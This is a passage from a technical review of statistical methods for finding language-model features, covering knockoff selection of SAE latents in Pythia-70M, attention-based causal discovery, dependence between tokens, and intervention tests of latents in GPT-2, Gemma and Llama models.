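Pythia-70M is a language model with 70 million parameters. Enkhbayar ran it on 4,096 sentences from SST-2, a dataset of film reviews labeled positive or negative by sentence, and recorded the latents of an SAE for the residual stream after layer 3. Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation, out of 32,768, and built a Gaussian knockoff of each. The model in step 2 was a logistic regression on all 1,024 variables, with a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero. The target false discovery rate was 0.1.

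The procedure selected 129 latents at a threshold of 0.158. We can check how many latents had scores on the opposite side. If k latents scored −0.158 or lower, the rule requires

(1 + k) / 129 ≤ 0.1,

so k is at most 11. With k = 12 the ratio would be 0.1008, just over the limit.

The highest-scoring latent, with W = 1.553, was active on 74% of the inputs. The third highest scored 1.289 but was active on only 5%.

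Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the 512 latents encode sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The claim about the rest would not follow even if the procedure worked perfectly, because knockoffs limit false selections but do not limit how many relevant latents are missed. The paper's counts suggest that the procedure missed some. W was positive for 332 latents and zero or negative for the other 180. Null latents should have positive W about as often as negative W, so at most about 180 of the positive scores should come from null latents. That leaves at least about 152 relevant latents, 23 more than the procedure selected.

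A null latent may also contain plenty of information about sentiment, if other latents duplicate it.

Enkhbayar interprets strongly negative scores (the lowest was −0.445) as a sign of misleading latents, whose knockoffs provide a more useful signal than the latents do. But null latents should produce some large negative scores by chance, and the threshold rule uses these to estimate the number of false discoveries.

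The paper also treats the gap between selected and rejected latents as validation. The mean W of the selected latents is 5.4 times the mean absolute W of the rejected ones, and Cohen's d, the standardised difference between the groups, is 1.79. But Enkhbayar sorted the latents into these groups by W, so a gap was inevitable. Splitting off the top quarter of a set of random Gaussian numbers gives a Cohen's d of about 2.7 by the same formula.

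The reported accuracy of 77.4% is weak evidence too. According to a figure caption, it comes from a classifier that used only the selected latents, but according to the main text, it comes from the one trained on all 512 latents and their knockoffs. Either way, it was measured on the training sentences, where a model with hundreds of inputs can score higher by fitting chance patterns. Training one classifier on the 129 selected latents and another on all 512, then comparing their accuracy on new sentences, would test whether the 129 come close to a Markov blanket within the pool.

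According to Enkhbayar, a researcher can report that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false. The theorem guarantees only that the false share averages at most 10% over repetitions, so the share in any one list can be higher. The study used a single random seed, and another draw of the knockoffs would probably have produced a somewhat different list.

### Sentiment labels and the model's computation

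The target variable in this study is the SST-2 label, not Pythia-70M's output. The selection would be the same even if the layers after the third did not use any of the 129 latents. The result therefore doesn't support the paper's description of the selected latents as genuine computational patterns.

Enkhbayar concedes in the limitations that a statistical association with the task does not necessarily imply causal importance, and suggests combining knockoffs with interventions. Enkhbayar did not ablate any latents in the study. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, cite it as an example of work that controls selection error but does not test the effect of intervening on the latents.

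To select latents that help predict the model's behaviour, one could append a prompt such as "Overall, the film was" to each review and change the target Y to the difference between the logits of "good" and "bad". The selected latents could still be proxies for other causes of that difference.

### Gaussian copies of sparse latents

The false discovery guarantee depends on the swap condition in step 1, which Gaussian knockoffs of SAE latents violate. SAE latents are never negative and are exactly zero when inactive, whereas Gaussian knockoffs are often negative and almost never exactly zero. Enkhbayar acknowledges the Gaussian approximation in the abstract, but claims in the list of contributions a guarantee that does not assume normality.

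This mismatch can produce false discoveries. Suppose the label depends on latent 1 only above a certain level, and latent 2 becomes active at about that level. Latent 2 is null if it adds no information about the label once latent 1 is known. But a logistic regression without curved terms can't represent the bend in latent 1's effect, so it uses latent 2 to approximate the bend. A valid knockoff of latent 2 would approximate it equally well. A Gaussian knockoff matches only means and covariances, so it would usually do worse, and latent 2 would have a positive W more than half the time.

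It is unclear how much this matters for the 129 latents. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (Barber, Candès and Samworth, 2018) proves that the worst-case increase in the false discovery rate is proportional to the error in the estimated distribution of each candidate given the others. It also cites cases where matching means and covariances was not enough for heavy-tailed variables. *Knockoffs for the Mass* (Roquero Gimenez, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) finds that the guarantee can fail even in very simple settings if the approximation is too crude. However, *Rejoinder* (2019), a reply to comments on knockoffs for genetic data, reports that knockoffs are typically quite robust in practice, because the full swap condition is much stronger than false discovery control requires.

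*When knockoffs fail* (Blain, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2024) tests the swap condition by training a classifier to distinguish the original data from data in which some variables are swapped with their knockoffs. If the classifier does better than chance, the condition has failed. For SAE latents, checking for negative numbers would be enough to tell the two apart. Blain and colleagues found violations in common settings, especially when the variables depended strongly on one another. In their simulations and brain-imaging experiments, they restored error control by building each knockoff from a model that predicts the variable from all the others.

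Roquero Gimenez and colleagues instead divide the data into clusters, each with its own Gaussian distribution, and draw a sample's knockoffs from the cluster it probably belongs to. This suits data with a few distinct modes. But 512 latents can switch on and off in far too many combinations to give each combination its own cluster, so a practical version would have to group similar combinations together.

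The Gaussian construction also loses power with this many variables. Enkhbayar gave all 512 latents the same s, which can be at most twice the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. Candès and colleagues warn that this eigenvalue tends to be extremely small when there are many variables, which makes the knockoffs nearly indistinguishable from the originals. *Rejoinder* describes a simulation with an almost singular covariance matrix in which one version of Gaussian knockoffs had no power. Given those warnings, 129 selections is surprisingly many. It could mean that the sentiment signal is very strong, or that the regression could distinguish real latents from their Gaussian knockoffs whether or not the latents were relevant. Knowing s would help decide between these explanations, but Enkhbayar does not report it.

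### Omitted latents and the reconstruction error

Enkhbayar chose the 512 candidates by their activity, without using the labels. This does not bias the comparison with knockoffs, but it makes the other 32,256 latents hidden variables. For example, a latent that responds only to a rare insult might be highly informative about sentiment but not active enough to be chosen.

Hidden variables can also make a latent with no information of its own non-null among the 512, because it is correlated with an informative latent outside the pool. The same happened to A in the five-variable example when B was hidden. Selecting such a latent does not count as a false discovery, since it adds information that the other 511 candidates lack, and more data makes its selection more likely.

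Adding the missing latents to the pool would reduce this problem but increase redundancy. Large SAEs often contain several latents for closely related concepts, and each one makes the others more predictable. With all 32,768 latents as candidates, few might remain non-null, for the same reason that all three variables were null in the example with X₃ = X₁ − X₂. Estimating the covariance would also require far more than 4,096 sentences. Grouping similar latents and testing the groups would be a reasonable compromise.

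Even then, the reconstruction error would remain hidden. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) provide indirect evidence in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that selected latents leave out information about labels. They trained classifiers for 113 yes-or-no tasks, using either the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B or up to 128 SAE latents as input. Giving researchers the option of SAE classifiers slightly lowered average performance when data were plentiful and balanced, and brought no consistent gain when data were scarce or unbalanced. The missing information could be in the reconstruction error or in the latents they left out. Classifiers with more latents did better, which gives some support to the second explanation.

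Adding the whole error vector to the candidates would not work, because almost every latent would then be null. Suppose we know the error and every latent except fⱼ. We then know the activation vector h apart from fⱼ's contribution. Any other active latent is a weighted sum of the entries of h plus a constant, so we can normally solve for fⱼ from its value. Each latent would therefore be an exact function of the other candidates whenever another suitable latent was active. A researcher could instead add a few summaries of the error, such as its directions of greatest variation, and see which of the 129 latents the procedure still selects.

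### Follow-up work in 2026

Several 2026 papers develop parts of this approach, but none appears to have repeated the Pythia-70M selection with valid knockoffs or ablated the latents it found. *Semi-knockoffs* presents a conditional independence test that works with any predictive model, has finite-sample guarantees and doesn't require splitting the data into training and test sets. *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) feeds both variables and their knockoffs into a neural network, but to select among the network's inputs rather than its internal features.

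*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses other SAE features as controls instead of knockoffs. It subtracts a feature's contribution from the activations, then compares the effect with that of subtracting features that have a similar firing rate and mean activation. This does not test conditional independence, since the matched features may correlate differently with the rest of the SAE. But researchers can ablate a matched feature and measure the effect on the output, which they cannot do with a knockoff because it exists only in their dataset.

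## Conditional independence between tokens in attention layers, and samples that are not independent

The Pythia-70M study treated latents as variables and sentences as samples. *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov, 2023) instead treated the tokens of a single input as variables. Its method, ABCD (attention-based causal discovery), uses the weights in a transformer's last attention layer to test which tokens are conditionally independent, and builds a causal graph from the results. This graph relates parts of the input to one another, so it cannot show which internal features determine the output. But ABCD is a constraint-based method that researchers have run on real transformers, and it depends on an unusual choice of what counts as a sample.

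### From attention weights to a causal graph

An attention head computes a matrix A, in which row i contains the weights that token i gives to all the tokens. Each row sums to 1. The head also computes a value vector for each token, and these vectors are the rows of a matrix V. The head's output is Z = AV.

Rohekar and colleagues compare this with a linear structural causal model, X = GX + ΛU. Here G contains the direct effects among the variables, U contains the exogenous variables and Λ scales them. Solving for X gives

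X = (I − G)⁻¹ΛU.

The matrix (I − G)⁻¹Λ contains the total effect of each variable on every other, along all directed paths. ABCD treats A as this matrix and each column of V as one set of values for U. It then takes these steps:

1. Run the network on the sequence and record A in the last attention layer.
2. Use AAᵀ as the covariance matrix of the tokens.
3. Convert the covariances to correlations, and calculate partial correlations from those.
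4. Start with an edge between every pair of tokens. Test each pair with no conditioning tokens, then with one, then with two, and so on, removing the edge if a test finds independence.
5. Orient the remaining edges as far as the independences allow.

Steps 4 and 5 are an existing algorithm, ICD (iterative causal discovery).

Suppose a sequence has three tokens. The first attends only to itself, the second attends equally to the first and itself, and the third attends equally to all three. The correlations are 0.707 for tokens 1 and 2, 0.816 for tokens 2 and 3, and 0.577 for tokens 1 and 3. Since 0.577 = 0.707 × 0.816, the partial correlation of tokens 1 and 3 given token 2 is zero. ABCD therefore removes the edge between tokens 1 and 3, even though token 3 gives token 1 a third of its attention.

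ICD allows for hidden common causes by returning a partial ancestral graph, which represents all the causal graphs that fit the independences. Each end of an edge has an arrowhead, a tail or a circle. A circle means the data are not enough to tell whether that end is an arrowhead or a tail. An edge with arrowheads at both ends means the two tokens share a hidden cause.

### Columns as samples

Each column of V has one value for each token, so the columns can serve as samples, and ABCD can learn a separate graph for each sequence. A head in a standard BERT model (an early transformer that reads text in both directions) has 64 columns. Rohekar and colleagues wanted separate graphs because constraint-based methods normally assume that one causal graph produced all the samples, which is doubtful when, for example, people choose films in different ways. A later recommender, *CausalRec* (2025),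 also uses a transformer's final-layer representations as samples for causal discovery.

The formula AAᵀ is correct only if the values of different tokens are uncorrelated across the columns of V and have equal variance. Rohekar and colleagues justify this assumption by the central limit theorem and the independence of the projections that produce the columns. But the central limit theorem describes the shape of a distribution and does not imply that two tokens' values are uncorrelated. Earlier attention layers have mixed information between tokens, so some correlation seems likely. In the three-token example, a correlation of 0.5 between the values of tokens 1 and 3 would raise their partial correlation given token 2 from 0 to 0.38. Researchers could check the assumption by correlating the rows of V.

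Rohekar and colleagues prove that the graphs ABCD returns include the true one if a causal model generated each sequence, the causal Markov condition and causal faithfulness hold, and each token's output vector uniquely represents the token. They reason that the vectors have the same causal relations as the tokens because each vector identifies its token. This step is questionable because vectors can identify every token without preserving the partial correlations that the tests use.

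### Explaining reviews and recommendations

A second algorithm, CLEANN (causal explanations from attention in neural networks), uses the graph to explain a prediction. It adds the prediction to the sequence, learns the graph, and proposes small sets of tokens that the graph connects to the prediction. It removes each set from the input and reruns the network, stopping at the first set whose removal changes the prediction.

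When there are no hidden variables, the smallest complete set of this kind is the prediction's Markov blanket. A hidden cause can enlarge the set. If token 3 shares a hidden cause with the prediction, and token 1 also causes token 3, then conditioning on token 3 makes token 1 informative about the prediction, so the set must include both tokens. A Markov blanket includes spouses for the same reason.

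The researchers tested CLEANN against two baselines on a BERT model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Pure-Attention searches for an explanation using the attention weights directly. Smart-Attention adds a token only if removing it narrows the gap between the original prediction and the runner-up. The table gives the average number of tokens per explanation, over 25,000 reviews of each length.

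| Review length in tokens | Pure-Attention | Smart-Attention | CLEANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.52 | 3.62 | 2.82 |
| 30 | 8.88 | 4.63 | 3.48 |
| 40 | 12.71 | 6.03 | 3.58 |
| 60 | 13.14 | 6.41 | 3.53 |

For one negative review, CLEANN chose "bad" and "but", while each baseline chose "bad" and an irrelevant word, "pizza" or "cinema".

CLEANN tries small sets before larger ones, whereas the baselines build up a set by following attention weights. This difference in search procedure could account for some of the difference in explanation length, so CLEANN's shorter explanations are not strong evidence for the graph. Running CLEANN's search on the tokens with the highest attention weights would show how much the graph contributes. The removal test gives more direct evidence about the prediction, but it intervenes on the input and does not depend on the graph being right.

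The recommendation task used the MovieLens 1M dataset and BERT4Rec, a transformer that suggests the next film from a viewer's history. CLEANN found a smaller explanation than Pure-Attention in about 25% of sessions and a larger one in about 10%. When CLEANN's explanation was removed from the history, BERT4Rec's new recommendation tended to rank higher in its original top five than when a baseline's explanation was removed. Rohekar and colleagues take this as a sign that CLEANN's explanation was specific to the first recommendation and that removing it left the others mostly unaffected.

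### GPT models trained on Othello and chess

*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to GPT models, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. This fixes the causal order, so the algorithm can add one token at a time and test only its edges to earlier ones. The new version also divides each row of A by its diagonal entry before computing the covariance, but this does not change any correlation, so the tests would give the same results without it.

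The experiments used models that other researchers had trained on records of real games, about 132,000 for Othello and 2.9 million for chess, without giving the models the rules. In one Othello game, the method drew an arrow from Black's first move to Black's second, which was possible only because the first had turned a disc black. It drew no arrow between Black's first move and White's reply, which did not depend on that move.

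To measure confidence in a graph, Rohekar and colleagues split the p-values from its independence tests at 0.01. The p-values should be spread out for independent pairs and cluster near zero for dependent pairs, so the score is the entropy of the larger p-values minus the entropy of the smaller ones. On sequences of random legal moves, both models were more likely to produce a legal next move when this score was high.

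For Othello, conditional tests provided information that pairwise correlations did not. The researchers compared the scores of sequences followed by legal moves with those of sequences followed by illegal moves, at six lengths from 15 to 30 moves. The difference was significant only at length 20 when they used pairwise tests alone, but it was significant at every length they examined from 15 to 22 when they used all the tests needed to build the graph.

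They also removed attention heads from the last layer, and removing low-scoring heads reduced legal-move accuracy less than removing high-scoring ones. This shows that the score is related to a head's importance, but a simpler property, such as how concentrated the head's attention is, might predict importance equally well.

Rohekar and colleagues calculate p-values with the Fisher z test but do not report the sample size it requires. With ten conditioning tokens, a partial correlation must exceed 0.35 to be significant at the 1% level if there are 64 samples, but only 0.08 if there are 1,000. The sample size affects both the graph and the confidence score, and AAᵀ does not determine what it should be.

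### Dependence between tokens in a document

A Markov blanket search over SAE latents would normally treat each token as a sample and each latent as a variable. The proofs that such a search is correct require independent samples from one distribution (i.i.d.), but tokens in a document share a topic and a style. Attention adds further dependence by carrying information forward, so the activations at one token would depend on those at earlier tokens even if the words were chosen independently at random.

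*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) measured the dependence between tokens' activations in two language models. Weighted sums of the previous 500 tokens' activations accounted for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activations. Part of that fit would occur even with unrelated vectors, because 500 of them span many dimensions. The correlations between tokens also varied with position, and the activations' intrinsic dimension, a rough measure of how many concepts they contain, grew over the course of a document, so activations at different positions do not come from the same distribution either.

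SAE latents show the same persistence. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that after a feature becomes active, its signal fades more slowly over the following tokens in natural documents than in shuffled ones. Lubana and colleagues also prove that the usual SAE training objective implicitly treats latents at different tokens as independent, because its sparsity penalty is a sum of separate terms, one for each token.

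### Effective sample size

Suppose a researcher records 128 tokens from each of 32 documents, 4,096 in total, and tests whether an irrelevant latent correlates with the target's residual, the part of the target that the variables in S do not explain. Within a document, the latent's values at any two tokens have a correlation of 0.3, and so do the residuals.

The test adds up the product of the latent and the residual over all tokens. Because the latent and the residual are independent of each other, the products at two tokens in the same document have a correlation of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Each token shares its document with 127 others, so the variance of the sum is

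1 + 127 × 0.09 = 12.4

times as large as it would be for independent tokens. The effective sample size, the number of independent tokens that would give the same precision, is 4,096 / 12.4, or about 330.

A test that assumes 4,096 independent samples therefore uses a standard error that is too small by a factor of √12.4, or about 3.5. Its 5% cutoff of 1.96 corresponds to only 0.56 true standard errors. A Gaussian variable exceeds that in absolute value about 58% of the time, so the test reports a dependence in more than half of the cases where there is none.

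A stricter threshold does not solve this. Even with a threshold of 4.6, the cutoff for 10,000 tests at an overall significance level of 5%, an irrelevant latent would still exceed it 19% of the time. If all 10,000 latents were irrelevant, about 1,900 would look dependent on the target.

The inflation depends on both correlations, so if the residuals were independent within a document, the variance would not increase, however persistent the latent was. The problem may ease as a search adds latents that track the topic to S, because these can reduce the correlation of the residuals. If that correlation falls to 0.05, the false positive rate falls to 25%.

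Recording more tokens from the same documents hardly helps if the correlation between tokens is the same at every distance. If that correlation is 0.3 for both variables, a document provides at most 1 / 0.09, or about 11, effective samples, however long it is. If the correlation fades with distance, longer documents provide more information.

### Pooling different prompts

Combining several types of prompt can also create or hide dependence. Suppose half the prompts are code and half are prose. A latent is on for 80% of the code prompts and 20% of the prose prompts, and the model predicts a semicolon at the same two rates. If the latent and the prediction are independent within each type, their correlation in the combined data is 0.36.

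If the researcher picks each prompt's type at random, the samples are i.i.d. draws from the mixture, and the dependence the test reports is real. But prompt type is a hidden common cause, so an irrelevant latent can be a proxy for it, as A was for B in the five-variable example.

Suppose another latent raises the chance of a semicolon from 0.3 to 0.7 in code and lowers it from 0.7 to 0.3 in prose. In the combined data, the chance is 0.5 whether the latent is on or off. Prompt type acts like the second input of an exclusive-or.

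Stratifying, which means testing each prompt type separately, handles both cases. Adding prompt type as a conditioning variable in a partial correlation fixes the first case but not the second, where the opposite effects still cancel. Stratifying leaves fewer samples for each test, and the researcher has to know which types to separate.

### Sampling and resampling documents

The simplest way to get independent samples is to take one token from each of many independently drawn documents. Fixing the token's position also keeps the distribution the same, though the result then applies only to that position. Using fewer tokens from the same 32 documents reduces the error rate but discards information:

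| Evenly used tokens per document | Total tokens | Effective sample size | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4,096 | 330 | 58% |
| 32 | 1,024 | 270 | 31% |
| 6 | 192 | 132 | 10% |
| 1 | 32 | 32 | 5% |

Running a language model on more documents can replace the lost samples. Getting 4,096 independent samples at position 128 would require processing about 524,000 tokens, which is a modest amount of computation. Neuroscientists can't replace lost samples as easily because a recording of neurons contains no repetitions of the same moment, as Biswas and Shlizerman noted in *Neuro-PC* (2020).

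Block resampling keeps all the tokens but treats each document as a unit. The researcher draws 32 documents at random with replacement, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times to see how much it varies. This preserves the dependence within documents but multiplies the computation by 1,000, so the half a million calculations in the earlier IAMB example would become 500 million. A faster alternative is to sum the products of the latent and the residual within each document, then estimate the standard error from the variation among the 32 sums. With either method, 32 documents are too few to estimate the very small p-values that a search over thousands of latents requires.

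Existing software provides some of these tools. Runge's *Tigramite causal discovery for time series* includes shuffle tests and bootstrap confidence estimates. Shuffling individual tokens would destroy the dependence within documents, so researchers would need to shuffle whole blocks. Tetrad's *Fisher Z Test* lets the user enter an effective sample size, such as the 330 in the example. This takes almost no effort, but one number cannot be right for every test, because some latents persist for much longer than others.

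One could also remove the part of each activation that can be predicted from the context. Lubana and colleagues developed Temporal Feature Analysis, which separates this predictable part from the new information at each token and assumes that only the new part is uncorrelated over time. Searching only over features of the new part might make the samples closer to independent, but it would miss slowly changing features, such as the topic, that may strongly affect the output.

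### The time-aware PC algorithm

Biswas and Shlizerman (2022) faced similar dependence in recordings of biological neurons. In *Statistical perspective on functional and causal neural connectomics*, they adapted PC, a standard constraint-based algorithm that infers a whole causal graph. Their time-aware version treats the same neuron at different times as different variables, so it can model influences over time instead of ignoring them. It works as follows:

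1. Choose a maximum delay τ, the longest time over which one neuron can directly influence another.
2. Cut the recording into windows of τ + 1 time steps, starting a new window every 2(τ + 1) steps. Each window is one sample, and the gaps between windows reduce the dependence between samples.
3. Run PC on a randomly chosen stretch of consecutive samples, and reverse any arrow that points backwards in time.
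4. Combine the time steps, so that an arrow from neuron u to neuron v means that u affects v at some delay up to τ.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on other stretches and keep the arrows that appear often enough.
6. Remove arrows whose estimated effect is less than a tenth of the largest.

With τ = 1, for example, the first windows cover steps 0–1, 4–5 and 8–9. *Causal functional connectivity in Alzheimer's disease computed from time series fMRI data* used this setting for brain scans taken three seconds apart.

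Biswas and Shlizerman compared time-aware PC with ordinary PC and with Granger causality, which tests whether one series helps predict another. They simulated three types of four-neuron network, 25 times each, and used two public benchmarks, one of river flow measurements and one from a synthetic system called the logistic map. They scored each method by the percentage of true connections it found minus the percentage of absent connections it wrongly reported.

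| Data | Time-aware PC | Ordinary PC | Granger causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear network | 100 | 59 | 33 |
| Nonlinear network | 100 | 61 | 33 |
| Recurrent network | 81 | 25 | 14 |
| River flow | 72 | 60 | 37 |
| Logistic map | 84 | 19 | 79 |

On the logistic map, two other time-series methods, selVAR and PCMCI, scored slightly higher, at 87 and 86, but on river flow they scored 54 and 45. All three methods in the table missed one connection in the recurrent network, apparently because the receiving neuron's influence on itself was much stronger.

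They then applied the algorithm to recordings from mouse brains. Its connection maps had correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 with maps based on partial correlations alone, whereas maps from Granger causality had correlations near zero. Nobody knows the true causal connections in these recordings, so the agreement shows that two related statistical methods gave similar results, not that the arrows are correct.

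In a language model, token positions would replace time steps. With 512 latents and τ = 10, time-aware PC would have 5,632 variables. Each 128-token document would provide six windows, so the 32 documents would provide 192 samples. If the within-document correlations stayed at 0.3, the false positive rate would be about 10%, as in the table for six tokens per document.

Choosing the maximum delay τ is harder for a transformer than for a recording of neurons, because attention can connect a token directly to any earlier token in its context. A small τ would omit some direct influences, while a τ as long as the document would leave only one window per document. Biswas and Shlizerman acknowledge that too small a τ leaves the samples dependent, and that rapid changes within a stretch of the recording can make the samples' distributions differ. The algorithm also assumes no hidden common causes,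 and they say that repeating the search and removing weak arrows only partly correct for these.

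## Four language models in which predictive features were tested by intervention

Even with independent samples and perfect tests, a feature can predict a network's output without affecting it, as the unconnected unit g did in the deterministic network. Suppose the output is Y = D + noise, where the latent D and the noise are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. Another latent, C, always equals D but has no influence on later layers. C and D then both have a correlation of 0.71 with Y. Raising D by 1 raises Y by 1, but raising C leaves Y unchanged.

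{D} and {C} are both Markov boundaries of Y, so a blanket search could return either. It will favour the copy, C, if the recorded values of the driver, D, are noisy. This can happen with an SAE latent, because part of the direction that later layers read may end up in the reconstruction error. If the recorded values of D contain extra independent noise with variance 1, their correlation with Y falls to 0.5, and their partial correlation with Y given C is zero. {C} is then the only boundary, and with unlimited data Grow-Shrink and IAMB both return C, which has no effect on Y.

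If the copy's record is also noisy, but less so (variance 0.1), the boundary contains both latents. However, the driver's partial correlation given the copy is only 0.08, so a search through 10,000 latents would need about 3,000 samples to find the driver.

Recorded values can have different conditional independences from the variables they measure, as *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2017) explains. *An Upper Bound for Random Measurement Error in Causal Discovery* (2018) adds that measurement noise, unlike the noise terms in a causal model, does not pass on to the variable's effects. A researcher who knew the variance of the noise could correct the covariances for it. Here, that would restore the tie between C and D but could not break it. Editing each latent in turn would break the tie.

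### Effects that natural prompts leave open

Guo and colleagues prove that a version of this problem affects every statistic calculated from recorded activations and outputs. In the example, C and D are equal on every prompt, so if we plot each prompt by its values of C and D, all the points lie on a diagonal line. We can learn from these prompts how the output changes along the line, but not how it changes when we edit C alone, because that edit moves the network off the line.

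Because C = D on every prompt, the equation

Y = (1 − t)D + tC + noise

fits the data equally well for any number t. But t is the effect of raising C by 1, so the data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

The theorem extends this to any number of dimensions. Let V contain all the directions in which activations differ between prompts. If the average edit does not lie within V, the observations are compatible with every value of its effect. In the proof, adding a slope perpendicular to V to the model's response changes the effect of the edit but none of the recorded outputs. The theorem covers correlations, rank tests and probe coefficients, and also Markov boundaries, since these depend only on the joint distribution of the recorded variables.

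In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members, so V had at most ten dimensions. More than 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit, which adds a multiple of a latent's direction to the activations, lay outside V. They caution that this does not mean natural activations occupy so few dimensions, and a larger sample would add dimensions to V. A more direct solution is to use the weights to compute the gradient, which gives the slope of the output in every direction, including those in which the activations do not vary across the prompts.

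### Four models and eleven tasks

Guo and colleagues studied GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE near the middle of each model. The eleven tasks included naming a country's capital, giving the last letter of a word, and subtracting two-digit numbers. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer, measured in standard deviations within each task.

They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and another 1,755 to measure effects. Within each task, they compared only prompts with the same answer and the same length in tokens. When they pooled all the prompts in a task instead, differences in answer and length typically accounted for 63% to 82% of a probe's slope.

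The candidates came mainly from FDFI, a feature-importance method that allows for correlations among latents. For each one, the researchers compared two predictions of what an edit would do:

- The intervention attribution multiplies the edit by the gradient on each prompt and averages the results. This is the edit's first-order effect, meaning the effect it would have if the slope stayed constant along the way. One backward pass through the network per prompt supplies the gradients for all latents at once.
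- The probe prediction comes from a linear regression of the output on how far the activation vector at the last token points in the latent's direction. It multiplies the regression slope by the average change that the edit makes to this quantity.

The difference between the two predictions splits exactly into three terms:

probe prediction − attribution = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance.

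Each row of the table isolates one term, using examples from the paper. Where there are two possible values, they are equally likely.

| Term | Latent values | Output | Edit | Probe prediction | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | h is −1 or 1 | h³ | add 1 to h | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted-variable term | C = D | D | add 1 to C | 1 | 0 |
| Edit-gradient covariance | h is 0 or 2 | h²/4 | set h to 0 | −1/2 | −1 |

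The Stein residual comes from curvature. A straight line through the two points in the first row has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points. The omitted-variable term arises when the probe's estimate for one latent includes the effect of another, as with the copy C, or when the edit changes tokens that are not inputs to the probe. The covariance matters for ablation, which makes a larger edit on prompts where the latent is more active. If the output is also more sensitive on those prompts, multiplying the average edit by an average slope gives the wrong average effect.

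In the third row, the full ablation lowers the output by 1/2 on average. The probe is right about this effect, but the attribution is wrong because the gradient gives the slope only at the starting point, and the curve flattens as h falls to zero. An attribution is therefore also a prediction that researchers have to check against real edits.

### Predictions compared with real edits

For the latents FDFI selected, the probe typically predicted a steering effect 22 to 36 times the attribution, depending on the model. For the latents with the largest probe slopes, the predicted effect was about 130 to 400 times the measured effect of a small steering edit.

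Some groups had only three prompts, so random error in the regressions could have inflated the slopes. Guo and colleagues tested this by simulating data in which the true probe slope equalled the attribution. In 20,000 simulations for each model, the median ratio of attribution to slope was never as small as the observed ratio. Random error explains more of the differences in sign. The attribution and the slope had opposite signs for 22% to 36% of the selected latents, but for only 27 (19%) of the 141 cases in which both were significantly different from zero.

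They also ablated the selected latents one at a time and compared the changes in output with the predictions for each prompt.

| Model | Latents in the SAE | Sign correct, gradient | Sign correct, probe | Correlation with real effect, gradient | Correlation with real effect, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 24,576 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16,384 | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
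| Gemma-2-9B | 131,072 | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32,768 | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The probe's sign rates look worse than guessing because a prediction of zero counts as wrong. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts no change whenever the latent is inactive there, even if the ablation removes the latent's activity at earlier tokens. This explains only part of the probe's failure. In a separate analysis, the researchers fitted probes to averages over all the prompt's tokens, which removed nearly all the zero predictions. The new probes still typically overstated the attribution by a factor of 3 to 18 and predicted the opposite sign in 16% to 54% of cases.

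The gradient is reliable only over a limited range. For very small steering edits, which changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, it matched the measured effect almost exactly. When the edit was as large as the latent's maximum recorded activation, the gradient predicted the sign of the effect correctly in 93% to 98% of cases, compared with 50% to 83% for the probe. At five times that size, the gradient's error was more than half the size of the predicted effect in 39% to 74% of cases.

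In one of the paper's examples, Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". FDFI selected 39 latents for this task. Ablating the top-ranked latent raised the probability only to 0.353, while ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403. The first ablation nevertheless changed the activations four times as much as the second. The gradient predicted both effects closely. On a prompt about Italy, however, the same two ablations changed the probability of "Italian" by less than 0.01.

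Guo and colleagues say they chose this example after seeing the overall results. Their selection rule required latents chosen by attribution to have a larger combined effect than latents chosen by FDFI, and only this model and task qualified. The example shows that a high rank does not always mean a large effect, but it does not show how often this happens.

### Choosing latents to edit

To investigate that question, the researchers used several methods to select sets of up to ten latents for each of 28 combinations of model and task. They then ablated each set on prompts not used in the selection. The effects in the table are average absolute changes in the answer's log-probability, in standard deviations, calculated from the differences the paper reports.

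| Selection method | Average effect of ablating the set | Combinations in which attribution had a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 1.07 | |
| FDFI | 0.58 | 23 of 28 |
| Difference in means | 0.35 | 24 of 28 |
| Rank test | 0.14 | 28 of 28 |
| Correlation | 0.12 | 28 of 28 |
| Probe slope | 0.01 | 28 of 28 |

Attribution had an advantage because it chose latents by estimating the quantity that the test measured. The differences among the other methods are more informative for a blanket search. FDFI, the only one of these other methods that allows for correlations among the latents, did best of them and beat attribution on Gemma-2-2B. The overall difference between FDFI and attribution was not statistically significant after accounting for the small number of tasks. A blanket search also allows for correlations, so it might do better than the simple correlations in the last rows,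 but the comparison didn't include one.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found a similar gap between relevance and effect. It gives each latent an input score, based on the words that activate it, and an output score, based on its effect on the text the model generates. Latents with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective even when they seemed relevant to the concept.

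*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that selecting the latents with the highest statistical scores was not the best way to steer. It suggests adding related latents that share the same concept. A Markov boundary would leave out any of these that were redundant, so even a correct boundary could be a poor set for steering.

### The case for observational methods

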